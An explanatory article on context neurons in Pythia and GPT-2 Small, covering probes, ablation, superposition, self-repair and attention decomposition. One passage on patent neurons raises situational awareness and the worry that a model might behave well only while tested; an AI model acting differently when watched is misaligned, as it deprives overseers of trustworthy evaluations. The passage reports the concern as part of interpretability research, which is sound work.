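# What context neurons do in language models

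## What a context neuron is and what counts as its function

A context neuron is a single unit in a language model whose activation tracks a property shared by most tokens of a text, such as being in French, being Go code or coming from a patent office. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Most neurons in such a network respond to many unrelated things, but a person can name what a context neuron responds to. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found context neurons in Pythia, a public series of language models from the research group EleutherAI, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

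Knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to know what it does. Experiments partly support the natural guess that a neuron active on German text makes common German words more likely to come next. They also show effects that pass through later layers, and many neurons that track a context well seem to have no effect. Most of the experiments on single neurons date from 2023 and used models that are tiny by today's standards.

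### Tokens, layers and the neuron formula

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In Pythia, "Harvard" is one token if a space precedes it and otherwise two, "Har" and "vard". An embedding table turns each token into a vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this starting vector to a context-free definition, which is enough to guess "pie" after "apple" from common two-word patterns but not much else.

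The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Both layers take their input from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, and add their output back to it. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

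Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP neuron therefore has no direct access to the neighbouring words. If its activation depends on whether a whole passage is in German, attention must already have moved information about the earlier tokens into the residual stream at that position.

The hidden units of the MLP layers are the neurons discussed here. For a residual-stream vector r (which the model first rescales in a normalisation step), a neuron's output is

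w_out · act(w_in · r + b)

The input weights w_in are a vector with as many entries as r, and their dot product with r measures how far r points in one direction. The bias b shifts the threshold. The nonlinearity act leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to about zero; Pythia uses a smooth version called GELU. The result is one number, the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the output weights w_out, a second fixed vector, by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

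So a neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, by a larger or smaller amount. Any number of later components can respond to that push, each through its own weights, and the push can also change the logits directly. One neuron may therefore have several functions at once, and finding one does not rule out the others.

### Context neurons and word detectors

Gurnee and colleagues define context features as high-level descriptions of all or most tokens in a sequence. Other neurons are tied to particular words. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that predicts the single token " an" and whose weights match that token's embedding. Others detect n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. They respond to "security" when it follows "social", but not to either word alone.

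Holding a token fixed while changing the text around it helps distinguish a context neuron from a word detector. For example, "die" is an article in German and a verb in English. A German context neuron should be active on "die" and most other tokens in a German paragraph, and inactive on "die" and most other tokens in an English one.

Researchers usually find context neurons with a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "is French" from the activations of only a few neurons, or just one. They measure the probe's accuracy by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the fraction of flagged texts that are French) with recall (the fraction of French texts that the probe flags). A high score means that the activation correlates with the label, but the neuron may respond to a slightly different property. For example, the French neuron in Pythia also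 responds to French names in text that is not French.

### Superposition, and why a context might get a neuron of its own

Many neurons respond to a mixture of features, which raises the question of why a model would have a neuron for French at all. The usual account starts from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share neurons or directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When features were often present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon.

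Sharing causes interference, the false signal one feature produces in another because their directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each present with probability p, share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. With p = 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The total expected squared error is 2p², or 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a code that keeps one feature exactly and always guesses 0 for the other. At p = 0.5, the two codes have the same error. Superposition therefore adds little error when features rarely occur together.

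Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the trade-off into an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the direction of the feature and the sum runs over all features, i included. Capacity is 1 when no other feature overlaps with this one and falls towards 0 as overlaps grow. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Training that minimises the loss hands out capacity until a little more of it would help every partly represented feature equally. A feature that would still gain more than the others even with a full dimension gets the full dimension, and a feature that gains too little from the very first bit gets none.

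Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that contexts belong at the top of this scale. Whether a text is French affects the prediction at every token, so representing it cleanly may justify a dedicated neuron. They also argued that n-gram features are well suited to superposition because only one n-gram of a given length can end at the current token, so these features never occur together. They thought contexts were less suited to it because contexts can occur together, as in a patent written in French, and can be present to different degrees. Consistent with this, the neurons in Pythia's early layers that picked out compound words such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated n-grams, while the apparently dedicated context neurons were mostly in the middle layers.

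The argument makes dedicated neurons plausible but does not prove that any exist. Rarity alone does not separate the two kinds of feature, since German may be rare in a training corpus too. Perhaps a better reason to expect a dedicated neuron is that a German text activates the German feature for hundreds of tokens in a row, together with all the features of German words and phrases, so any feature sharing its direction would suffer interference throughout. The toy models mostly use independent features, so they do not capture this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. It is also hard to show that a neuron responds to only one feature, because a sufficiently rare second feature would be missing from any sample of text.

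Context neurons may also prevent interference. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the small model Pythia 70M and speculated that it keeps detectors of German phrases from responding by mistake to other text.

Researchers lost some interest in single neurons for a time and favoured sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a new set of directions for describing a layer's activity. Single neurons have since regained some favour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

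### The sentiment neuron and the doubts about it

The best-known forerunner of the context neuron is a unit in a different kind of network, a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a hidden state forward from step to step. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained such a network, with 4,096 units, solely to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked the sentiment of the review. A threshold on this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

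Radford and colleagues also intervened on the unit, holding it at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) questioned how much the classifier depended on the sentiment neuron. When they deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs, accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences, and from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. They then drew 100 units at random, 1,000 times, and found that most draws beat the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result shows that plenty of information about sentiment lay outside that neuron. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the test sentences, the accuracy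 of a classifier on the network's final state fell to 52.17%, so the final state largely reflected the sentiment of the last few words.

These results count against the claim that one unit held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. They are weaker evidence on whether the network used the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from a classifier trained on top of the network. They did not remove it from the network itself and measure how well the network still predicted the next byte. For transformers, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment feature across a range of models, and that changing it changes their behaviour. Such a direction need not coincide with any one neuron.

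### Ablation, attribution and paths

To learn whether a model uses a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the output. In an ablation, they replace the activation with a chosen value. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists the common replacements: zero, the mean over many inputs, the original value plus noise, or the value from a different input. If a neuron always has some background activity that later layers rely on, zero ablation removes that background along with the information the neuron carries, so the damage overstates how much the model relies on the information. Gurnee and colleagues used zero ablation. Quirke and colleagues fixed their German neuron at its average activation on English text, which leaves the background in place.

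The usual yardstick is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a neuron adds 1 to the logit of a certain German word and changes no other logit, and that without the neuron the word had a probability of 0.10. The odds of 1 to 9 are multiplied by e, about 2.72, so the new probability is

0.10e / (0.10e + 0.90) ≈ 0.23

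If the word comes next, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.46. If another word comes next, that word's probability has shrunk by a factor of 1.17 and the loss rises by 0.16. The push therefore lowers the average loss only where the German word occurs more than about 16% of the time. A neuron that raises the word's logit only in German text can meet that condition when a constant addition to the logit would not. The benefit also depends on the probability the rest of the model already assigns to the word. If that had been 0.90, the same push would have lowered the loss by only 0.07.

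Direct logit attribution estimates a neuron's direct effect on the logits from the weights alone. The dot product of w_out with a token's column in the unembedding matrix gives the amount by which one unit of activation raises or lowers that token's logit, ignoring the final normalisation. Only differences between tokens matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The method misses any effect the neuron has through later layers.

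To cover that remainder, researchers divide a neuron's effect by route, using terms that, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) recounts, come from causal mediation analysis in statistics. The direct effect is the change a neuron makes to the logits without passing through any later layer. The indirect effect is the change it makes through later attention or MLP layers. Quirke and colleagues measured each with two runs of the model:

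- For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the activations of all later layers. In a second run they ablated the neuron but put the stored activations back, so that the later layers behaved as if nothing had happened.
- For the indirect effect, they stored the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated, then inserted them into a run in which the neuron was intact.

The two increases in loss may not add up exactly to the increase from a plain ablation, because the softmax and the final normalisation are nonlinear.

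Ablation can make a component look less or more important than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A component can therefore matter in normal operation but show only a small ablation effect. They illustrate the opposite error with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops a bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region, so the immediate failure came from the disturbance to other regions rather than the loss of the silenced region's own function.

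### Six senses of "function"

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a description of a component's functional role can state what causes the component to activate, what effects that activation has, or preferably both. The label "German neuron" states only the cause. Claims about the effects of context neurons use the word "function" in at least six senses, each requiring different evidence.

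| Sense | What the neuron does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the next token's logit directly | Adds to the logits of tokens common in the context | Direct logit attribution; a direct effect on the loss |
| Conditioning later layers | Changes how later neurons respond when predicting the same token | An indirect effect, traced to particular later neurons |
| Adjusting confidence or attention | Makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter, or changes which earlier tokens later attention heads draw on | Changes in the spread of the probabilities or in attention weights |
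| Supplying information for later tokens | Leaves a result at one position for attention to collect at a later one | Higher loss at later positions after ablation at earlier positions only |
| Controlling generated text | Alters the language or tone of what the model writes | Changed output when the neuron is held at a chosen value |
| No measurable use | Tracks the context, with no detectable consequence | Ablation leaves the loss unchanged |

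The senses overlap. A neuron that conditions later layers may do so through attention, and an ordinary ablation applied at every position mixes effects on the current prediction with effects carried over from earlier tokens. The indirect effect is a total over many routes, so a large total alone does not show which routes produce it. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Establishing a role requires specifying what operation the neuron performs and predicting which quantities should change, and which should not, when it is disturbed.

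Researchers often control generated text by holding a neuron at a value it would seldom keep for long by itself. The experiment with the sentiment unit shows that the network's output depends on the unit, but not how much the unit contributed to the network's ordinary predictions.

The last row of the table matters in practice. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons in Pythia 70M that at some point in training separated German from English text with an F1 score of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Some may be redundant, so that other neurons compensate when they are ablated. Some may matter only on kinds of text that the test did not include. Others may do nothing, since a neuron can correlate with German because its inputs do, even if nothing later in the model uses its output.

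All of these possibilities arose under one training objective. Pythia and GPT-2 were trained only to lower the loss on the next token, summed over every position in the training texts. For each weight, training computes how a small change would alter that sum through every route by which the weight affects it. A neuron's activation at the 40th token can alter the prediction of the 41st directly or through later layers, and it can alter the prediction of the 200th through attention. Errors at the 200th token therefore help shape what the neuron does at the 40th. Radford and colleagues described their recurrent network similarly, saying that its hidden state keeps whatever the model has learned to preserve for predicting future bytes.

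For a context neuron, "beyond next-token prediction" can sensibly mean only that the neuron does more than add directly to the logits of the next token. It cannot mean that the neuron works outside the training objective. Training lowers the total loss, but this doesn't guarantee that every effect of a neuron is useful. It can leave behind side effects and neurons that no longer help lower the loss.

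## The French, Go and patent neurons in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues searched for context neurons in seven Pythia models. The smallest, Pythia 70M, has 12,288 MLP neurons in 6 layers, and the largest, Pythia 6.9B, has 524,288 in 32 layers. All seven learned from the same texts in the same order, so differences between small and large models cannot come from the training data. The texts come from the Pile, a public collection that includes Wikipedia, GitHub, patents and the emails of the energy company Enron.

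The search covered three kinds of context, each with nine labels:

| Kind of context | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 28,084 extracts from the proceedings of the European Parliament | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| Programming language | 5,397 source files from GitHub | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML |
| Data source | 8,413 extracts from the Pile | Court opinions, Enron emails, GitHub, Hacker News, medical abstracts, scientific preprints, Stack Exchange, US patent office, Wikipedia |

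The extracts were at most 512 tokens long. For code, a program identified the language of each file, and Gurnee's team kept only the files it labeled with more than 90% confidence. They turned every label into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French rather than one of the other eight languages.

### How a one-neuron probe finds a candidate

A context should hold for the whole text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text. For neuron j they then computed

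s_j = (average over French texts) − (average over all other texts)

and kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference. They trained the probes on these. A probe that may use only one neuron amounts to a threshold. It labels a text French if the neuron's average activation lies above some value, and not French otherwise. They scored the probes on texts that had played no part in the training. This matters because the best of several thousand neurons will owe some of its lead to luck on the texts that singled it out.

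The best single neuron reached an average F1 score of 0.83 across all seven models and more than 100 features, which also included grammar and facts about people. Eight neurons together reached about 0.90, and a random neuron reached 0.57. Many neurons evidently correlate at least weakly with a given property of a text, so a modest score proves little.

Suppose a test set has 900 texts, 100 of them French, and the probe flags 110 texts as French, 95 of them correctly. Precision is 95/110, or 0.86, and recall is 95/100, or 0.95. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.90.

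High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than its label, or to several unrelated things. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, a neuron for passive verbs was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than its label. One verb neuron in the same model was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

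Averaging a neuron's activation over a text can hide which tokens it responds to. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would still have a high average on French texts, because every French text contains nouns. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the candidates' activations token by token, and found neurons that were active on tokens of one context and almost nowhere else. They show a French neuron, a Go neuron and a patent neuron in detail, and add 21 more examples: language neurons from the 70M model, code neurons from the 1B model and data-source neurons from the 6.9B model.

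All the natural-language texts are parliamentary proceedings, so the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French political speech. Parliamentary style alone could not have produced the result, though, because the texts in the other eight languages are also parliamentary proceedings.

### Token disambiguation

The Go neuron, 1B.L6.N3108, is neuron 3,108 in layer 6 of the 1B model. To learn what it might do, Gurnee and colleagues looked for tokens on which its activation differed most between programming languages. One was "return", which is a keyword in many languages but activates the neuron only in Go code.

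Distinguishing between programming languages helps the model predict the next token. After "return", "nil" is common in Go, "None" in Python and "null" in Java, but the embedding of "return" is the same in every language. The model therefore needs information from earlier tokens, which attention supplies. In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token and cannot contain a context neuron.

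Gurnee's team call this token disambiguation and offer it as one explanation of what context neurons are for. It could work in two ways. The Go neuron's output weights might raise the logit of "nil" directly. Or a later neuron might combine the two facts that the text is Go and that the token is "return". Let x be 1 if the text is Go and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the token is "return" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

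max(0, x + y − 1)

is then active only when both are true, and its own output weights can favour "nil".

Comparing activations does not show which of these happens, or whether the model uses the distinction at all. It is also unclear whether disambiguation is a separate function. A neuron that is active on nearly every token of Go code will respond differently to the same token in Go and in other languages, simply because it tracks the context.

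*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports causal evidence for a related kind of disambiguation, between the senses of a word such as "bank". GPT-2 distinguished such senses with 73% accuracy. Ablating neurons that responded selectively to one sense lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that responded alike to both lowered it by less than 1. Ablating the neurons for the financial sense also made sentences about financial institutions harder to predict, but not sentences about river banks. These results make it more likely that models use context-dependent activations to interpret ambiguous tokens, but the experiments ablated groups of neurons, concerned single words and did not test the Go neuron.

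### Ablation in a small and a large model

Gurnee and colleagues then zero-ablated each context neuron at every token. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. This is much better evidence that the model uses the neuron than a high F1 score is.

The effect depended heavily on model size. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French texts by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. If the small model's loss on French is 3, an 8% increase adds 0.24, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on (geometric) average. If the large model's loss is 2, a 0.2% increase adds 0.004, which lowers the probability by 0.4%.

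Gurnee's team do not say which context the 0.2% refers to. The neurons they show from the 6.9B model track data sources, so the two figures may compare French with patents. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) compared French neurons in the 70M, 1B and 6.9B models and found that ablating one raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. The decline therefore seems real, even if the factor of 40 is uncertain.

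### Do more neurons share the work?

The 6.9B model has about 43 times as many neurons as the 70M model, and the ablation effect fell by a similar factor. This would be expected if the number of neurons carrying information about the context grew in proportion to the total number of neurons, but two data points cannot establish that.

A one-neuron probe cannot settle the matter either, because it picks the best neuron and ignores the rest. Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that duplicate each other. Finding them all would require removing each neuron from the probe's inputs once it is found, then probing again. Ablating these neurons one at a time and then together could show whether they compensate for one another. If they do, ablating them all should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

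They may have found similar redundancy elsewhere. Ablating single neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had little effect on how well the model classified people by these facts. They suggested that other neurons might hold the same information, or that an earlier layer might already have computed it.

Wang and colleagues interpret the decline differently. They propose that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, and that this is a key reason why larger models perform better. The French ablations are weak support for this because they measure how much a model depends on a neuron, and a neuron that responds only to French could still matter very little. In fact, Wang's team observed that the neurons they ablated were typically monosemantic, since the loss rose markedly only on French.

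*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tests selectivity more directly. For 1,000 random neurons from each of six models with 70M to 6.9B parameters, it finds the feature each neuron responds to most strongly and measures how far those responses stand out from the neuron's responses to everything else. The preferred feature stood out less in larger models. This result describes typical neurons, because a random sample can easily miss rare ones. If the 6.9B model had ten neurons devoted to French, a sample of 1,000 from its 524,288 neurons would almost certainly miss all ten.

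The proportion of monosemantic neurons can also fall while their number rises. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that small artificial networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, but that the proportion peaked at one neuron per feature. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models tended to represent programming languages with fewer neurons, and that some contexts had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. So it is doubtful that contexts in particular lose their dedicated neurons as models grow.

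### Neuron splitting

A larger model might instead divide a context among several narrower neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call this neuron splitting and credit the idea to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In their example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

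If French split in this way, ablating one of the narrower neurons would make the model's predictions considerably worse on some French text and no worse on the rest, so the average effect over all French text would be small. The best single neuron would also have high precision but lower recall.

If the large model had separate neurons for political French, literary French and other genres, that would not explain a small effect of ablation on parliamentary text. A probe trained on parliamentary proceedings would select the neuron for political French, and ablating it would still hurt predictions on those proceedings. A split by topic or grammatical role might explain the small effect.

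Gurnee and colleagues left a detailed study of splitting to future work. They suggested training probes to predict the activation of a broad neuron from the sum of a few narrower ones. A good fit would show that the narrower neurons together respond to the same text as the broad one, but ablations would still be needed to show that they do different things. Work on sparse autoencoders has the same gap. A larger autoencoder often replaces one unit with several narrower ones, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the narrower units have distinct causal roles. They warn that such a split may reflect only how the autoencoder was trained. That particular warning does not apply to neurons, because they are part of the model itself.

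### Self-repair

The ablation might also understate what the neuron does, because later components can partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

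*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text from the Pile. When a head is ablated, self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token.

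Part of it came from the normalisation before the unembedding. This step divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow. If nothing else in the model reacts,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If a logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Almost two fifths of the loss is hidden, even though no later neuron or head has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise against zero ablation, the method behind the 8% and 0.2% figures, because it changes the length of the vector most.

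Another part came from later neurons that normally cancel some of a head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this kind of cancellation for individual MLP neurons. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap in logits between the right and the wrong verdict. Ahmad's team shifted these neurons gradually from their normal activation to the one they had on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict, and fitted the line

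E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activation and −1 when they have the opposite one. The constants "own" and γ belong to the later unit. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the main signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of these were counterweights. Because the response was close to a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation does not switch on a backup. The counterweights already oppose the main neurons in the intact model, and ablation only removes the signal they were responding to.

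Self-repair could therefore make a French neuron look less important than it is, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the models. If the neuron in the 6.9B model had an effect of 8%, later components would have to compensate for about 97.5% of it to leave 0.2%. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was less complete than this on average. They also found it in models as small as Pythia 160M, so it probably reduces the figure for the 70M model as well. However, they measured only the repair of direct effects, and neither they nor Ahmad and colleagues ablated a language neuron. For now, sharing among more neurons seems the most plausible main cause.

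The true/false experiments also show that single neurons can matter a great deal in larger models. The comparison with French is limited because those experiments measured one narrow decision, while the 0.2% is an average over every token. A neuron could be decisive for a few tokens and barely change that average.

### Do the neurons respond to one feature only?

Gurnee and colleagues report that the neurons do not always match their labels. The French neuron also responds in non-French text to French names and other words strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers leave in their code.

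Both exceptions make sense if the neurons track what kind of token is likely to come next. After a French first name, a French surname is likely even in an English newspaper. Inside a comment in a Go file, the next token is more likely to be an English word than Go code. If so, "French" and "Go" are only approximate names for what the neurons track. Nobody has tested this interpretation on these neurons, but it fits the training objective better than the idea that they classify whole documents.

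A high F1 score can also hide other triggers, because precision depends on how common the labelled texts are in the test. Suppose a neuron flags 95% of French texts and 1% of all others. If one text in nine is French, as in the probing data, its precision is 0.92. If one in a hundred is French, its precision is only 0.49, so more than half of the texts it flags are not French. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but in a larger body of text, less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

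Rare triggers are the hardest to exclude. The parliamentary extracts contain about 14 million tokens. If a trigger never appears in a random sample of that size, one can be 95% confident only that it occurs less often than about once in 4.8 million tokens, so it could still occur some 2,000 times in 10 billion tokens. Parliamentary proceedings are also far from a random sample of the Pile, so they provide little evidence about triggers in poetry or code.

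Another Pythia neuron, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70M model, shows that this can happen. It responds to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues first charted its activations on 300 million tokens. When they ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). For the French neuron, they recommend examining the strongest activations in kinds of text where one would expect little French.

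If the French neuron also responded to something else, the ablation results would still hold, because the loss on French text would still depend on the neuron. But its label would be incomplete, and an intervention meant to change only French could also affect other text.

### Patent neurons and situational awareness

The patent neuron is active on text from the US patent office and mostly inactive on the other parts of the Pile. Gurnee and colleagues remark that data-source neurons like this one could count as a "minimal precursor for situational awareness", because a model could use them to detect whether a text comes from the training or the test distribution. In AI safety, situational awareness means that a model knows it is a model and knows its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used. Researchers worry that a model with this knowledge could behave well only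 while it is being tested.

The remark describes a possible use, but the experiments do not show a model using the neurons this way. The labels distinguish patents from emails or court opinions, all of which are in the training data. The probe texts came from the Pile's test set, so the patent neuron responds to patents that the model never saw in training. To work as a test detector, the neuron would need to respond to a difference between tests and training, and a later part of the model would have to act on that difference. The ablations support the neuron's use in predicting the next token of a patent.

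## The British and American English neuron in GPT-2 Small

The Pythia experiments show that some neurons track context, but not how attention supplies that context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) explains how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Some of the heads compute roughly a running average over the last 50 or so tokens, and certain neurons respond to that average. One of them, neuron 704, is active on Commonwealth English (British, Australian and so on) and inactive on American English.

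### Separating position from content

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector from the current token and takes its dot product with a key vector for that token and for each earlier one. These dot products are the attention scores. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which gives attention weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' output vectors, one per token, and adds the result to the residual stream.

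GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. A first-layer key therefore has one part that comes from the token and another that comes from its position. The score is the sum of two corresponding parts, and exponentiating a sum gives a product. The attention weight of position i is then

a_i = pos_i · c(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j · c(x_j)

where x_i is the token at position i and c(x_i) is a factor that depends on which token it is. The other factor, pos_i, is the attention that position i would receive if all the tokens were identical. Gibson calls these position weights the head's positional kernel.

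The formula is approximate because GPT-2 normalises the sum of the two vectors before computing the key, which mixes position with content. Gibson compared the approximate attention weights with the true ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions. At worst, this changes the head's effect on a neuron by 5% of the difference between the effects of the tokens that push the neuron up and down the most.

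The heads differ mainly in their kernels. An earlier post on the same work, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, sorts them by behaviour. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, which suits them to detecting n-grams. Heads 1 and 5 attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the role of head 11 is unclear. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 supply the context. Their attention decays slowly over about 50 tokens and depends only weakly on what the tokens are.

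### Why the denominator is nearly constant

The denominator in the formula makes attention hard to analyse. Because it includes every token so far, the attention that "colour" receives depends on all the other words in the text. In the six slowly decaying heads, however, the denominator is an average of c over many tokens, and such averages vary little. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator would be approximately

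Var(c) · Σ_i pos_i²

For a head that attends equally to m tokens, the sum of squares is 1/m. If the standard deviation of c is half its mean, the standard deviation of the denominator is 7% of its mean with 50 tokens and 22% with five. The argument therefore works for the slowly decaying heads but fails for those that attend only to the last few words.

Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators, with "the" as the current token. They stayed fairly steady within a text, and each head's denominators clustered around a common value across 1,000 random web texts. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most. Their denominators depend on the share of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and code produced outliers in heads 6 and 8. A later post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, estimates that treating the denominator as constant causes an error of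 up to 25% in the worst heads on ordinary prose, and much less in the others.

Gibson therefore ran the model on one calibration text with an average share of stop words, recorded the six denominators, and used them as constants for all other texts.

### A weighted sum over the preceding tokens

Once the denominators are constants, each token has a fixed effect, whatever the other tokens are. The six kernels are also similar enough for one median kernel to stand in for all of them. The six heads together then add approximately

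Σ_i pos_i · contribution_j(x_i)

to the input of neuron j. The contribution of a token t is

contribution_j(t) = Σ_h c_h(t) · (v_h(t) · w_in) / (D_h · S)

where the sum runs over the six heads. The vector v_h(t) is what head h writes to the residual stream for token t, and w_in holds the neuron's input weights. D_h is the constant denominator, and S is the scale of the normalisation before the MLP layer.

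The table shows how to calculate the sum for a five-token text, "My favourite colour suits the", and for the same text in American spelling. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Position weight | Contribution, British spelling | Weighted | Contribution, American spelling | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| favourite / favorite | 0.15 | 6 | 0.9 | −6 | −0.9 |
| colour / color | 0.20 | 8 | 1.6 | −8 | −1.6 |
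| suits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 2.5 | | −2.5 |

If the neuron has a bias of −1 and receives no other input, its total input is 1.5 for the British text and −3.5 for the American text. After the nonlinearity, its activation is about 1.4 for the British text and almost zero for the American text. In GPT-2 Small, the weights are spread over far more tokens. If "colour" had a weight of 0.02, it would add only 0.16, and the neuron would stay inactive without several other British words nearby.

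Gibson compares this sum to naive Bayes classification, a simple statistical method for sorting texts. A naive Bayes classifier adds up, for every word t in the text,

ln( P(t | British) / P(t | American) )

If "colour" were 20 times as common in British text as in American text, each occurrence would add ln 20, or about 3.0. The method is naive because it ignores word order and treats the words as independent. The six heads also largely ignore order, but they give recent words more weight. They average rather than add, so 500 tokens of British text don't produce a larger result than 100 tokens with the same mix of words.

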